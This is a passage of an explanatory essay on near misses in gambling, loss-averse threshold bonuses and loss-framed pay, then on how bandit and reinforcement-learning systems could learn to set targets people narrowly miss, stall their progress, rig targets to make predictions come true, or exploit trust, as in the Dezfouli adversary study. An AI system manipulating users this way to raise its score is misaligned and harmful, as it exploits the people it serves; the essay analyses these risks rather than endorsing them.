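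Their simulation is more useful for showing how much the near-miss rate depends on the bets. They counted a near miss when a player had bet on a number next to the winning one, either on the wheel or on the betting table. Two betting strategies produced no near misses. Equal bets on ten scattered numbers produced them on 64% of spins, because 24 of the 27 losing numbers were next to a number the player had chosen. Software that suggests bets could therefore change how often people nearly win without tampering with the wheel. Slot machine manufacturers can change the rate more directly. Barton and colleagues report that, according to manufacturers' design documents, some machines produce near misses much more often than chance would, a practice that Queensland in Australia has banned.

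### When near misses did predict a win

The other experiment people often cite for persistence is by Côté and colleagues (2003). Participants first played 48 spins of a three-reel machine, with nine wins and 12 near misses. Then the wins stopped for everyone, but the near misses continued for half, which avoids one problem with the 30% study. Those who still saw near misses played significantly longer.

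Pisklak and colleagues noticed a flaw in the first phase. Each of the nine wins came immediately after one of the 12 near misses, so the spin after a near miss had a 75% chance of winning, compared with 19% for spins overall. Anyone who noticed this pattern had a sensible reason to continue. The experiment shows that people persist when near misses have predicted wins, but near misses on slot machines don't predict wins.

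In a study by Strickland and Grote (1967), more people chose to continue if winning symbols tended to appear on the early reels, which made losses look closer to wins. But those who continued played about the same number of spins in both groups. Reid (1986) tried twice to repeat the study and found no significant effect either time.

### The failed replications

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own experiments, starting with pigeons. After a bird pecked a white circle, three more circles lit up from left to right. Three red circles meant food. If only the left and middle circles were red, it was a near miss, because the bird could expect food until the last circle lit up. If only the middle and right circles were red, the researchers called it a far miss. Both patterns had two red circles, so they differed only in when the bird could tell that no food was coming.

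After training, the food stopped, and either near misses or far misses replaced the wins. Each bird went through both versions. The eight pigeons averaged 613 pecks with extra near misses and 784 with extra far misses, the opposite of what Skinner's account predicts. When the researchers made the unlit circles blue, the averages were 678 with extra near misses and 573 with extra far misses. Neither difference was statistically significant.

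The human experiment used the same patterns with 296 students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on one play in five. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. The 178 students who got that far kept playing for about as long with extra near misses as with extra far misses, and no difference between the groups was statistically significant.

This is fairly weak evidence that near misses have no effect, because the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if the type of miss made no difference as if it did. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. The game was also unlike a real slot machine. A play cost 5 cents and returned 8 on average until the wins stopped, yet 40% of the students left before then. King-Parker and Sharman, citing later work, suggest that the plain circles may have lacked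 features that matter, such as spinning reels.

A third experiment raises doubts about using extinction tests, which measure responding after food stops. Eight new pigeons learned that one colour meant food and another meant none, and almost all of their pecks at the two signals went to the food colour. The researchers then stopped the food and showed that colour after either 80% or 20% of the birds' responses. The average number of pecks differed by about one between the two rates. If even a signal with a well-learned meaning fails to prolong responding, an extinction test is a poor way to detect whether something is rewarding. Pisklak and colleagues use this result to question earlier studies that found an effect, but it also weakens the null results in their own first two experiments.

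Studies using other methods also give little evidence that near misses prolong play. In two studies, pigeons preferred options without near misses. Rats in another experiment were more likely to try to collect a prize after a near miss than after a clear loss, but near misses didn't make them play longer once the prizes stopped. Sundali and colleagues (2012) analysed 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino and found no sign that near misses led to more bets or longer sessions. Near misses did affect where people bet next, with some moving towards the number they had just missed and others away from it.

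In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak called for replications with other groups, such as problem gamblers. Most of the persistence experiments used students or people without gambling problems, but a business that makes much of its money from a few heavy players would care most about how those players respond to near misses.

### Faster play and larger bets

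The strongest recent evidence for a near-miss effect comes from Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), in *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*. They recruited people online to play a simulated three-reel machine on which a third of spins were near misses, with two matching symbols followed by a different one. They registered their predictions in advance and tested each outcome on a separate group of 148 to 172 people.

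People said they had a stronger desire to continue after a near miss than after an ordinary loss. They also started the next spin sooner and, in the experiment on bet size, bet more on it, so near misses affected behaviour as well as ratings. But Palmer and colleagues did not test whether near misses made people play for longer, an effect that Pisklak and colleagues had looked for and not found. The two sets of results are compatible, and Pisklak and colleagues had suggested that the reels might influence things like the amount bet without affecting persistence.

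People rated near misses as more pleasant than ordinary losses, contradicting both the prediction and the 2009 experiment. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the test. This result is hard to reconcile with the frustration account, which would otherwise explain the faster play. Skinner's account fits the pleasant feeling but not the speed. The illusion of control could explain both, since people who think they are improving might feel encouraged and hurry to try again, but the scratch-card experiment did not support it.

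### Why the measures disagree

Someone who plays 200 spins provides nearly 200 measurements of speed and bet size, but only one of when they quit. An experiment can therefore detect a small change in speed much more easily than an equally small change in when people quit.

A near miss may affect the next spin without changing how long someone plays. It could prompt them to press the button half a second sooner, when they were going to press it anyway. Whether they are still playing an hour later depends more on their money, their plans for the evening and how bored they are.

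Reported urges are an even less direct measure of behaviour. An average rating of 35 out of 100 is still a weak desire to gamble, and people weigh it against the cost. Overall, 31% of students bought another scratch card when it cost $2 of their $5 winnings, and 18% did when it cost all $5. The price appears to have mattered more than the near miss, though this compares two separate experiments.

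The measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone brings $50 to a machine that keeps 10% of each bet on average, and makes ten $1 bets a minute. They lose about $1 a minute, so the money lasts around 50 minutes. If near misses make them play 5% faster and bet 5% more, they lose about $1.10 a minute and the money runs out after around 45 minutes. The session is shorter, but the machine still earns $50. If the person instead has more money to spend and always stops after 50 minutes, the session length stays the same and the machine earns about $55.

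### What a system could gain

Near misses would most clearly raise the score of a system scored on bets per minute or money per bet, since Palmer and colleagues found that both speed and bet size rose. For a system scored on total revenue, the effect depends on how people decide to stop. Near misses would raise revenue from players who stop at a certain time, but not from players who stop when a fixed budget runs out, unless near misses lead them to exceed it.

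The evidence gives little reason to expect near misses to help a system scored on minutes of play, and faster spending could lower its score. A small benefit is still possible, because an experiment with 178 students could not detect a 1% increase in playing time. A company with millions of users could detect that increase and might find it worth having. There is even less reason to expect a benefit for a system scored on return visits, because none of these experiments tracked whether people came back.

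These conclusions apply to near misses that don't predict the result of the next attempt. A system that controls both the misses and the successes could also place near misses just before successes for a while, so that people learn to treat them as a good sign, and then make successes rarer. Côté's experiment demonstrated this option by accident. People would have a good reason to persist at first, and would find out that it no longer applied only by continuing to lose.

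## Why the most profitable pay scheme can be a threshold bonus

Workers can leave a job if they dislike how it pays, just as gamblers can leave a machine if they dislike its near misses, so an employer choosing a target has to consider what it will cost to keep people as well as how much work they will do. Economic theory suggests that the cheapest way to motivate workers who dislike losses may well be a fixed bonus for passing a threshold. But if those workers understand the scheme and are free to leave, the threshold should be one they usually pass.

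### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists study pay schemes as a principal-agent problem. An employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to make an effort, but can see only results, such as sales, which also depend on luck. A fixed wage gives the worker no financial reason to try hard. Pay that depends on results provides one, but it also exposes the worker to luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay in return.

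In the standard theory, which goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in 1979, pay should depend on every signal that carries information about effort and on nothing else. *Loss Aversion, Moral Hazard, and Stochastic Contracts* (Ho, 2021) describes this informativeness principle as one of the few general results in the field. In the standard model, stronger evidence of hard work always earns more, so a salesperson's pay should rise a little with almost every extra sale. Many real contracts are much cruder and just pay a bonus for reaching a quota.

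*Binary Payment Schemes* (Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk, 2010) offers an explanation in which the worker is loss-averse and the reference point is the pay the worker expected. Since that pay is uncertain, the worker compares the actual amount with every amount they might have received, giving more weight to the more likely amounts. An earlier version of the paper, *The Optimality of Simple Contracts* (2008), illustrates this with a wage of $5,000 for good performance, $4,400 for mediocre and $4,000 for bad. A worker who performs badly feels a loss of $400 and another of $1,000. One who does a mediocre job feels a loss of $600 and a gain of $400.

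To see why fewer wage levels are better, suppose that someone who works hard has a 50% chance of a good result, a 40% chance of a mediocre one and a 10% chance of a bad one, and that λ is 2. Each gap between neighbouring wages adds to the worker's expected disappointment by the size of the gap times the chance of ending up above it times the chance of ending up below it. The $600 gap between the mediocre and good wages adds 600 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $150, and the $400 gap between the bad and mediocre wages adds 400 × 0.9 × 0.1 = $36. The scheme is therefore worth $186 less to the worker than its average pay, and the employer has to make up the difference.

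Now suppose that slacking off would cut the chance of a good result from 50% to 30%, and the chance of at least a mediocre one from 90% to 60%. Slacking off would then cost the worker $240 in expected pay, half from each gap. The employer could create the same $240 incentive with a single $800 bonus for anything better than a bad result, and expected disappointment would fall from $186 to $72. A smaller bonus would be enough, because slacking off would now also make disappointment much more likely.

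The incentive and the disappointment that a pay gap creates both grow in proportion to its size. The employer should therefore put all the money into the one gap that creates the most incentive relative to disappointment, which results in only two wages, however finely the employer can measure performance. Under ordinary risk aversion, the burden of a gap grows faster than the gap itself, so it is better to spread the money over many small gaps.

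The two-wage result is exact only for a worker who dislikes losses but has no ordinary risk aversion, though Herweg and colleagues show that it still holds when the worker is slightly risk averse. A scheme with two wages doesn't need to have a threshold, since the employer could in principle pay the higher wage for a scattered set of outcomes. The most profitable scheme pays a bonus for every outcome above a cutoff when each individual outcome is very unlikely, as when an employer measures sales to the nearest dollar.

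### Why toss-ups are expensive

With two wages, the arithmetic becomes simple. Call the bonus b and the worker's chance of winning it p. A worker who wins, which happens with probability p, compares the bonus with the 1 − p chance of having missed it and feels a gain of (1 − p)b. A worker who misses feels a loss of λpb. On average, the feelings come to p(1 − p)b − λp(1 − p)b, or a cost of

(λ − 1)p(1 − p)b.

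For a $100 bonus and a λ of 2, the expected disappointment is equivalent to losing $25 if the worker has a 50% chance of earning the bonus, and $9 if the chance is either 10% or 90%. Raising the chance from 80% to 90% reduces the disappointment because the outcome becomes more certain, while raising it from 10% to 20% increases the disappointment because it mostly raises the worker's hopes. When λ is 2, subtracting the disappointment from the expected bonus leaves exactly p²b, so the $100 bonus is worth $81 to someone with a 90% chance, $25 at 50% and only $1 at 10%.

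Suppose effort costs the worker $16 and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, wherever the target is set. The employer sets the bonus just high enough to make the effort worthwhile, then adjusts the fixed pay until the worker is just willing to take the job. The effort then costs the employer $16 plus compensation for the worker's expected disappointment.

| Target | Chance without and with effort | Bonus needed | Expected disappointment | Cost to the employer |
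|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70%, 90% | $50 | $4.50 | $20.50 |
| Toss-up | 30%, 50% | $100 | $25 | $41 |
| Long shot | 0%, 20% | $400 | $64 | $80 |

Without loss aversion, all three targets would need an $80 bonus and cost $16. With loss aversion, the toss-up costs twice as much as the easy target. In practice, effort may raise the chance of success more for a toss-up than for a nearly certain target, but the difference would have to be large to offset the extra cost. Even if effort raised the chance from 10% to 50%, the toss-up would cost $32.67, which is still more than the easy target.

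The conclusion reverses for gain-seekers, whose λ is below 1. For someone with a λ of 0.5, the suspense of an even chance at $100 is worth an extra $12.50. A system that learned individual targets might give such people targets they have an even chance of hitting, and they would have no reason to object.

### Turning a blind eye

Very loss-averse workers can react to a difficult target by giving up. Suppose a worker with a λ of 3 can raise their chance of a $100 bonus from 10% to 40% by working harder. At 10%, the bonus is worth $10 minus $18 of disappointment, or −$8. At 40%, it is worth $40 minus $48, also −$8. The extra effort raises the worker's average pay by $30 but leaves them feeling no better off, so they won't try if the work is at all tiring.

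Herweg and colleagues suggest that the employer could sometimes pay the bonus even when the worker misses the target. Suppose the employer does this after a random half of all misses. The worker's chance of a bonus is then 55% without effort and 70% with it. Effort raises the chance by half as much as before, but the value of the bonus rises from $5.50 to $28, so the worker has a reason to try.

Ho shows that such a scheme can motivate a worker with any degree of loss aversion, and that it can cost less than an ordinary bonus even when the ordinary bonus would also work. If results are weak evidence of effort, λ must be at least 2 for this saving, but if they are almost conclusive, nearly any loss aversion is enough. In Ho's model, the employer always gains by making the bonus slightly more likely and the punishment for missing it slightly harsher, up to a limit on how little the worker can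 receive. At that limit, the best scheme pays the bonus after every good result and some bad ones. Ho's real-world examples include a fixed wage with a small risk of dismissal, and team bonuses that a weak performer still receives if a colleague succeeds.

This randomness favours the worker, who knows the odds in advance. Pinduoduo's users did not know theirs.

### What a threshold costs the employer

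The workers in these models choose their effort once, but real salespeople can watch their total through the month and adjust. Once they have earned the bonus, they have little reason to keep selling unless they also earn a commission on each further sale. Those who are too far behind to earn the bonus also have little reason to continue.

Threshold bonuses can also change when a sale happens. Herweg and colleagues cite the economist Paul Oyer's point that annual quotas encourage salespeople to manipulate prices and the timing of business to increase their own income. A salesperson who is short of the quota in December can offer a discount to bring a January order forward, and one who has already met it can delay a December order until January. US manufacturers' sales are in fact higher at the end of their fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. A system scored on monthly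 sales might count orders moved from one month to the next as a success.

### When a near-miss target pays

The case for easy targets assumes that workers know their chances and that the employer has to compensate them for disappointment. If workers misjudge their chances, a near-miss target can be profitable. Suppose a loss-averse worker with a λ of 2 believes they have a 90% chance of winning a $100 bonus, but the true chance is 50%. Beforehand, the bonus attracts the worker as much as a certain $81 would, but it costs the employer only $50 on average. Missing a bonus that seemed nearly certain hurts more than losing a toss-up. If the worker keeps expecting to win, the average outcome, counting both money and feelings, is as bad for them as losing $35.

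Most people would notice after several months that they were winning only half the time. An operator could delay that realization by letting newcomers win nine times in ten before lowering their chances. This works much better if workers can't see how the operator sets the target, since they may then blame their own performance.

If workers can't leave, the employer doesn't have to compensate them for disappointment, but that alone doesn't make near misses profitable. In the table above, paying these workers only the bonus would cost $45 on average with the easy target and $50 with the toss-up. A near-miss target makes more sense if the target itself raises workers' expectations, so that a higher target gets more work out of them without a larger bonus.

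*Expectations or rational expectations* (Young, 2024) models this situation with a planner who sets a goal for a doer, who might be an employee, a student or the planner's future self. The doer's effort, e, is the probability of a success worth v. The planner judges the burden of this effort to be C(e), but the doer feels it as C(e)/β, where β is between 0 and 1, so a low β means the two disagree widely. The goal, g, is also a probability of success, and the doer comes to expect it. Failing then brings an average felt loss of λgv, where λ measures the pain of a loss relative to the value of success.

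The doer works until the marginal cost of effort, C′(e), equals βv(1 + λg), so a higher goal always produces more effort. The planner wants C′(e) to equal v, and gets this by setting the goal at (1 − β)/(βλ), as long as that is no higher than 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the planner's ideal is a 60% chance of success. If β is 0.8, the best goal is 25%, which the doer easily exceeds. If β is 0.5, the doer gives effort twice as much weight as the planner thinks it should get, and the best goal is 100%. The doer then reaches the planner's ideal of 60% but falls short of the goal.

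This model is the best counterexample to the idea that near misses require naivety, because nobody in it has to be wrong about how hard the doer will work. It does assume that the planner ignores the doer's felt losses and that the doer can't refuse the goal or ask for compensation. Young still finds goals that the doer misses when the planner shares the fear of failure, but that planner measures failure against the effort it expects rather than the goal it set. Success must also depend partly on chance, because if effort determined the result exactly, the doer would work just as hard for a goal they barely met.

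Young argues that people won't learn to stop missing such goals, because missing them isn't a mistake. But the model covers a single goal, and it seems doubtful that someone who has missed a target for six months would still expect to hit it. Young cites a survey in which 25% of marathon runners achieved their goal time, and an experiment in which 53% of students completed as many practice exams as they had aimed for. These figures fit the model, but they also fit simple optimism. Frequent misses can also occur where no operator profits from them, as in these two cases.

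### Contracts that depend on a mistake

Research on contracts that exploit customers supports the idea that misjudgement matters. In a 2004 model, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier showed how a gym can charge a high flat fee and little or nothing per visit to profit from people who overestimate how often they will exercise. In *Overestimating Self-Control*, they examined three years of records for 7,978 members of three US health clubs. Members with a flat monthly fee of more than $70 paid over $17 per expected visit, although they could have paid $10 a visit instead. Some may have willingly paid extra to avoid thinking about the cost each time, but a simpler explanation is that they misjudged their future behaviour.

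Credit offers a closer parallel to a near-miss target. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models lenders who offer cheap loans with a strict repayment schedule and a large penalty for falling slightly behind. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that most credit cards charge no interest if the customer pays the whole balance on time, but charge interest on all purchases if even $1 remains. The borrowers in the model give extra weight to the present and underestimate how much they will do so in the future.

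A borrower can lose money by misjudging their own impatience only slightly. In a simplified example, a borrower can repay $100 this month or $140 next month. When signing the contract, they expect to count next month's dollars at 75% of their value, so $140 would feel like $105 and they plan to repay $100 on time. When the time comes, they count those dollars at 70%, so $140 feels like $98 and they delay. An error of five percentage points costs them $40. If they had expected 71% instead, the lender could still exploit the error by raising the later payment to $142. A borrower who correctly predicted 70% would foresee the delay and refuse the contract.

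Heidhues and Kőszegi prove a general version of this result, in which borrowers who are only slightly overoptimistic are much worse off than those who predict their behaviour correctly. Underestimating one's self-control does no harm. Competition doesn't remove the problem. Lenders in the model only break even, because they use the penalty income to fund attractive headline terms. A lender with honest terms would look expensive to anyone who expected never to pay a penalty. By the same logic, a platform that advertised realistic bonuses could lose workers to one that advertised larger bonuses and rarely paid them.

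The remedy they analyse is to ban penalties disproportionate to the shortfall, so that someone who falls a little behind pays only a little extra. This would make slightly naive borrowers better off and leave fully informed ones no worse off, at least when lenders can tell the two apart. The equivalent for a bonus would be to pay most of it to someone who gets most of the way to the target. That would weaken a near-miss target, but also lose the advantage of having only two wages.

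These models show that a firm can profit from shortfalls its customers fail to predict. Because they deal with self-control and leave out loss aversion, they can't show that near misses themselves are profitable.

### Paying in advance and taking it back

If falling short of expected pay hurts, describing the same bonus as a possible loss should make people work harder. An employer can do this by paying the bonus in advance and reclaiming it if the worker misses the target, or by describing the pay as a full amount minus deductions. Dozens of experiments have tested these approaches. They test how employers describe a target, not where they set it, but they are the most direct evidence on how strongly loss aversion affects paid work.

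Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, combined 26 of these experiments. Loss framing raised output by an average of 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies). The average was 0.33 in the laboratory but only 0.02 in the field, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.07. Small laboratory studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that researchers or journals left weaker results unpublished. A statistical correction for this reduced the laboratory figure to 0.02. Loss framing had about the same effect with threshold bonuses as with pay per unit.

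They then ran their own experiment with 268 students, who counted the ones in grids of ones and zeros for four minutes at a time. In one version, students earned 25 cents for each correct grid, up to 100 grids. In the other, they received $25 in advance and had to return 25 cents for every grid short of 100. Students completed 30.2 grids on average when paid in advance and 29.3 when paid per grid. Nobody completed more than 50 in either version, so every student fell at least 50 grids short of the full $25. If a target motivates people most when they are close to it, this design may have missed most of the effect.

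When students chose how to work in another round, 66% preferred the ordinary version and 22% the loss frame. Almost all of the extra output came from those who preferred the loss frame. They completed about 3.5 more grids with it, which only brought them up to everyone else's level. An employer who imposed the loss frame on everyone would annoy most people and get very little extra work from them.

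A much larger field experiment suggests that loss framing can even reduce output. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) reports an experiment with 294 car dealerships. The manufacturer gave them separate monthly targets for two groups of models, with a larger bonus for one group. For four months, randomly selected dealers received their bonuses in advance and had to repay them if they missed their targets. These dealers sold 2.3 fewer cars a month than the others, a difference of about 4%. If prepayment had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time.

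Prepayment did make dealers less likely to finish a month just short of the larger bonus. Some sold enough extra cars to reach it. Others sold fewer of the models it covered, and there was some evidence that they turned to the other group of models instead. Pierce and colleagues conclude that loss framing encourages people to avoid losses, which they can do by working harder, shifting effort between targets or taking fewer risks. People in the laboratory tasks could do little except work harder, which may be another reason those tasks produced larger effects.

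The results from education are more favourable. *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion* reports that maths scores rose by 0.20 to 0.40 standard deviations when teachers received a bonus in advance and had to return it if their pupils didn't improve enough. An ordinary bonus had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, but this alone doesn't show that the two bonuses differed. In *Cutting our losses*, Olitsky and Cosgrove (2023) started some students on 100% for each assignment and deducted marks for errors and missing work. These students' learning gains were 5 to 13 percentage points larger than those of students who built up marks from zero, and most of the benefit went to students with low maths scores.

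The most recent of these experiments, *Learning to win by fearing to lose* (Ertl, Holb and Bakó, 2026), compared ordinary scoring, loss-framed scoring and a mixture of the two in a university course. Loss framing improved results throughout the semester and in the final assessments, and the effect did not fade. This matters for any system that sets targets repeatedly, because most earlier experiments were over within hours. The study found no difference by gender or ability, but in a school experiment by Valentin Wagner, pupils with loss-framed scoring attempted more questions while the weaker ones lost motivation.

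Loss framing may work better in classrooms partly because marks cost the teacher nothing and students can't easily switch to a course with more pleasant scoring. An app that awards points to people who depend on it is in a similar position. But workers with other offers can leave an employer that uses loss framing, and most of the students in Ferraro and Tracy's experiment rejected it once they had a choice.

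## How a learning system finds the threshold

The employers in these pay models work out the best target from what they know about workers' dislike of losses. A learning system can find good targets without that theory by trying different ones, recording what people do, and using the high-scoring ones more often. Its operator may never find out why those targets work.

### A learner that tries targets

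A bandit, named after the slot machine called a one-armed bandit, is one of the simplest learning algorithms. It chooses from a set of options and increasingly favours those with the highest average score so far. It also has to explore by trying other options in case one is better. A common rule is to choose the option with the best average nine times in ten and a random option otherwise.

When the options are targets, the bandit repeatedly looks up a person's history, sets a target, measures the effort that follows, and updates its average for that target among people with similar histories. The Fitbit trial ran this loop with messages instead of targets. Lee and colleagues report that users' step patterns before the study, their weight and their age most influenced the software's choices.

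To see where the loop can lead, suppose the loss-averse person from the effort example (λ = 2) also gets a fixed benefit of 2 from taking part, perhaps because they enjoy the app. They quit if their total utility would fall below 0. The system's score is the person's effort, minus 0.2 for the small prize they get whenever they meet the target.

| Target | Effort | Utility of taking part | Result | System's score |
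|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Met | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Met | 1.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.375 | Met | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | Met | 2.8 |
| 3.1 | 3 | 0.3 | Just missed | 3 |
| 3.2 | 3 | 0.1 | Just missed | 3 |
| 3.3 | 0 | −0.1 | Quits | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.5 | Quits | 0 |

With a target above 3, the person stops at 3, as before. Each 0.1 added to the target increases their felt loss by 0.2. Their utility falls to 0 when the target is 3.25, and they leave if it is any higher.

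Suppose the bandit can choose any of the eight targets in the table and deals with a new but identical person each time. It might start with a target of 2 and score 1.8. When a random trial of 3 scores 2.8, it switches to 3 and stays there until it happens to try 3.1 or 3.2, which each score 3. When it tries 4, the person leaves and the bandit records a 0. Eventually it gives more than nine people in ten a target of 3.1 or 3.2, and they finish just short of it. The bandit stores only eight averages, and no part of the program represents a loss, a reference point or a near miss.

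Real effort varies from day to day, which slows learning. If the standard deviation is 1 unit, the bandit needs about 200 trials of each target before the difference between 2.8 and 3 is twice its standard error. Comparing those two targets on one person would take more than a year, but a company could do it in a day with 400 people. Random trials also drive away about one person in 40, because two of the eight targets make people quit.

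### Which assumptions produce the near miss

As in the original effort example, the system chooses a near miss only because success carries a penalty. Any penalty is enough, but a small one is hard to detect. With a penalty of 0.01, the bandit would need about 80,000 trials of each target to detect it.

The misses stay narrow because the person can quit. If the person had to stay, a target of 10 would also score 3, and the bandit could settle on it just as easily.

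The shape of the value function also matters. The example leaves out diminishing sensitivity, which gives people the strongest reason to finish when they are close to a target. If α = ½ and λ = 2, the person reaches every target up to about 3.28 and leaves if it is higher. The bandit's best choice is then about 3.28, which the person just beats, for a score of about 3.1. They still work until taking part is barely worthwhile, but they succeed. For people to speed up near a target and still narrowly miss it, something has to stop them on the final stretch, such as a deadline, bad luck or a system that slows their progress.

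People may also lower their expectations. Suppose someone who keeps missing a target of 3.2 comes to expect only 90% of whatever number the app shows. Their reference point and their effort both fall to 2.88. The bandit will then find that targets between about 3.34 and 3.61 bring the effort back up to 3. If the person discounts the targets further, the targets will rise again, and the gap between the stated target and the result will keep growing. An investigator looking only for narrow misses could overlook this growing gap.

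If people stop believing in the target altogether, they go back to 1 unit of effort, and the system does much worse than it would have with an honest target of 3. But a bandit that judges each target by the same day's effort can't easily learn this, because it attributes the low effort to today's target when last week's misses caused it.

### When today's target affects tomorrow

Reinforcement learning can handle delayed effects. The learner tracks the person's current situation (the state) and estimates the total score it can expect from each state onwards. It can then accept a lower immediate score to reach a state with a higher estimated total.

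Suppose people believe in targets until they have missed three days in a row, and then ignore them for good. Over 30 days, constant near misses would score 36, with three days at 3 and 27 days at 1. A target of 3 every day would score 84. The best repeating pattern is two near misses followed by a success, which scores 88. A reinforcement learner could find this pattern if its state included the number of consecutive misses, and it would then let people succeed just often enough to keep them trying.

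Under other assumptions, looking further ahead removes the near misses. The model by Mintz and colleagues includes a weight, p, for how much a person dislikes missing a goal. Leaving out the effect of counselling, it changes from one day to the next as follows:

p(tomorrow) = γ × p(today) + μ if the person met today's goal, and γ × p(today) if they missed it.

In the worked example, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.4. Someone who always succeeds keeps a weight of 2, and the system can get 3 units of effort from them. A near miss saves the system a prize worth 0.2, but it lowers the weight to 1.6 and the next day's effort by 0.4. The lost effort adds up to 2 units as the effect slowly fades. A near miss is therefore worthwhile only for a system that counts tomorrow's score at less than about 36% of today's.

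A reinforcement learner can also keep the target fixed and control a person's progress toward it. Suppose someone puts in 1 unit of effort a day when the target is far away and 3 units when it is near. Each day, the system determines whether that effort moves them forward. When they reach the target, they receive a prize that subtracts 1 from the system's total reward, and they start again. If effort always moves them forward, they alternate between far and near days and have a 5% chance of leaving after each one. They stay for 20 days on average, and the system's expected total reward is about 30, starting from when they have just got near the target.

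The system could instead hold the person near the target indefinitely, collecting 3 a day until they give up. Stalling makes people more likely to leave, but it yields more reward as long as the daily chance of leaving is no more than about 9.9%. At 8%, for example, stalling wears people out faster and they stay only 12.5 days on average, but the system collects 37.5. A system that looked only one day ahead would also stall people near the target, but it would have no reason to bring them there, because a day far from the target scores 1 whether or not they move forward.

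### Incentives to control a person's state

A causal influence diagram can reveal such incentives before anyone trains the system. It shows the system's decision, its score and the relevant facts about the person, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the first worked example, one chain of arrows runs from the target to the person's reference point, then to their effort, and finally to the score. Another runs from the target to whether the person succeeds, then to the cost of the prize, and finally to the score.

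A system has a control incentive over something if the system can raise its score by influencing that thing. The computer scientist Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that this requires a chain of arrows in a causal diagram, running from the decision through that thing to the score. The target-setting bandit has such a chain through the person's reference point. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and the incentive is zero if the person ignores targets.

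The diagram also shows how planning ahead changes a system's incentives. Today's target affects how far people will trust tomorrow's. If the system's score covers only today's effort, no arrow leads from tomorrow's trust to the score, so the system has no incentive to control trust, although it may damage it as a side effect. If the score includes tomorrow's effort, today's target can affect the score through trust. The system then has an incentive to control trust, which could mean protecting it, as in the model by Mintz and colleagues, or using it up. A control incentive is therefore a reason to look more closely at a system, but not proof of manipulation. Simulated recommender systems that shift users' opinions have the same kind of incentive.

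Even a score that looks harmless, such as prediction accuracy, can reward a system for influencing its users. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, point out that a platform can make its predictions more accurate by pushing users towards the predicted behaviour. Statisticians usually treat behaviour as fixed and try to improve the prediction, but a platform that influences its users can reduce the error by changing either one. For example, a system scored on predicting whether people will reach a target could set the target so high that everyone fails, and then correctly predict failure. The paper is a theoretical analysis and offers no evidence that any platform does this.

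### An adversary trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, provide the best experimental evidence that software can learn to exploit people's choices. They recorded people doing an ordinary version of a task and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice. They then used this network to simulate a person and trained a second program, the adversary, against it with reinforcement learning. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

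The adversary needed hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run on real people, so a network stood in for them. Dezfouli and colleagues report in the supplement that this network needed only 3 to 10 memory units, depending on the task, which is tiny compared with modern AI models.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its score went up whenever the person chose the square it was promoting. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't just make one square pay more often. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the simulated person to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the promoted square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that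 equal rewards might suggest.

In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the promoted square heavily, then cut back once the person had settled on it. It assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so most of those rewards went unseen. Some simulated people tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back, so the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

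These tactics were specific to people. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. It got Q-learning to choose the promoted square 73% of the time, but the simulated person only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learning to choose that square 55% of the time. An exploit that works on one kind of learner may have little effect on another, and a system that learns from people's data has an advantage over one that relies on a general theory of learning.

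The second task tested attention. People had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, which appeared on 90% of 350 trials, and hold back when they saw another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no data on how people responded. The 139 people given its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of 23%. The adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but kept them far enough apart that people didn't become alert to them.

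The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the person received 20 units and could hand any number of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary chose what share to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It paid back a lot at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a version that repaid random shares. They trained another version to equalize the two sides' earnings, and it narrowed the gap when tested on 155 people. The same method can therefore produce fair treatment or exploitation, depending on what the adversary is rewarded for.

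Across the three tasks, the adversaries learned to exploit habits, trust and lapses of attention, although the researchers hadn't programmed in a theory of any of them. The tactics also worked on people whose data wasn't used in training. This supports the central claim behind the worry about near-miss targets, that a system can find a human weakness using only a score and a record of behaviour.

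None of the tasks in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment had a target, so it can't show whether an adversary would learn to use distance to a target, or whether near misses would help it. Sessions were short and people could earn a few dollars at most, so they had little reason to quit or to work out what was happening. The researchers also chose exploitative goals for some of the adversaries. In the first task, for example, the adversary scored points for steering people. A commercial system scored on minutes or completed tasks would learn to exploit people only if doing so raised its score.

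The method also has a technical weakness, because an adversary may push people into situations that the original data doesn't cover, where the simulated person's behaviour is a poor guide to real people's. If an app has only ever set goals of 8,000 to 10,000 steps, a network fitted to its records could be badly wrong about how people would respond to a goal of 14,000.

### Later work on trust and reference points

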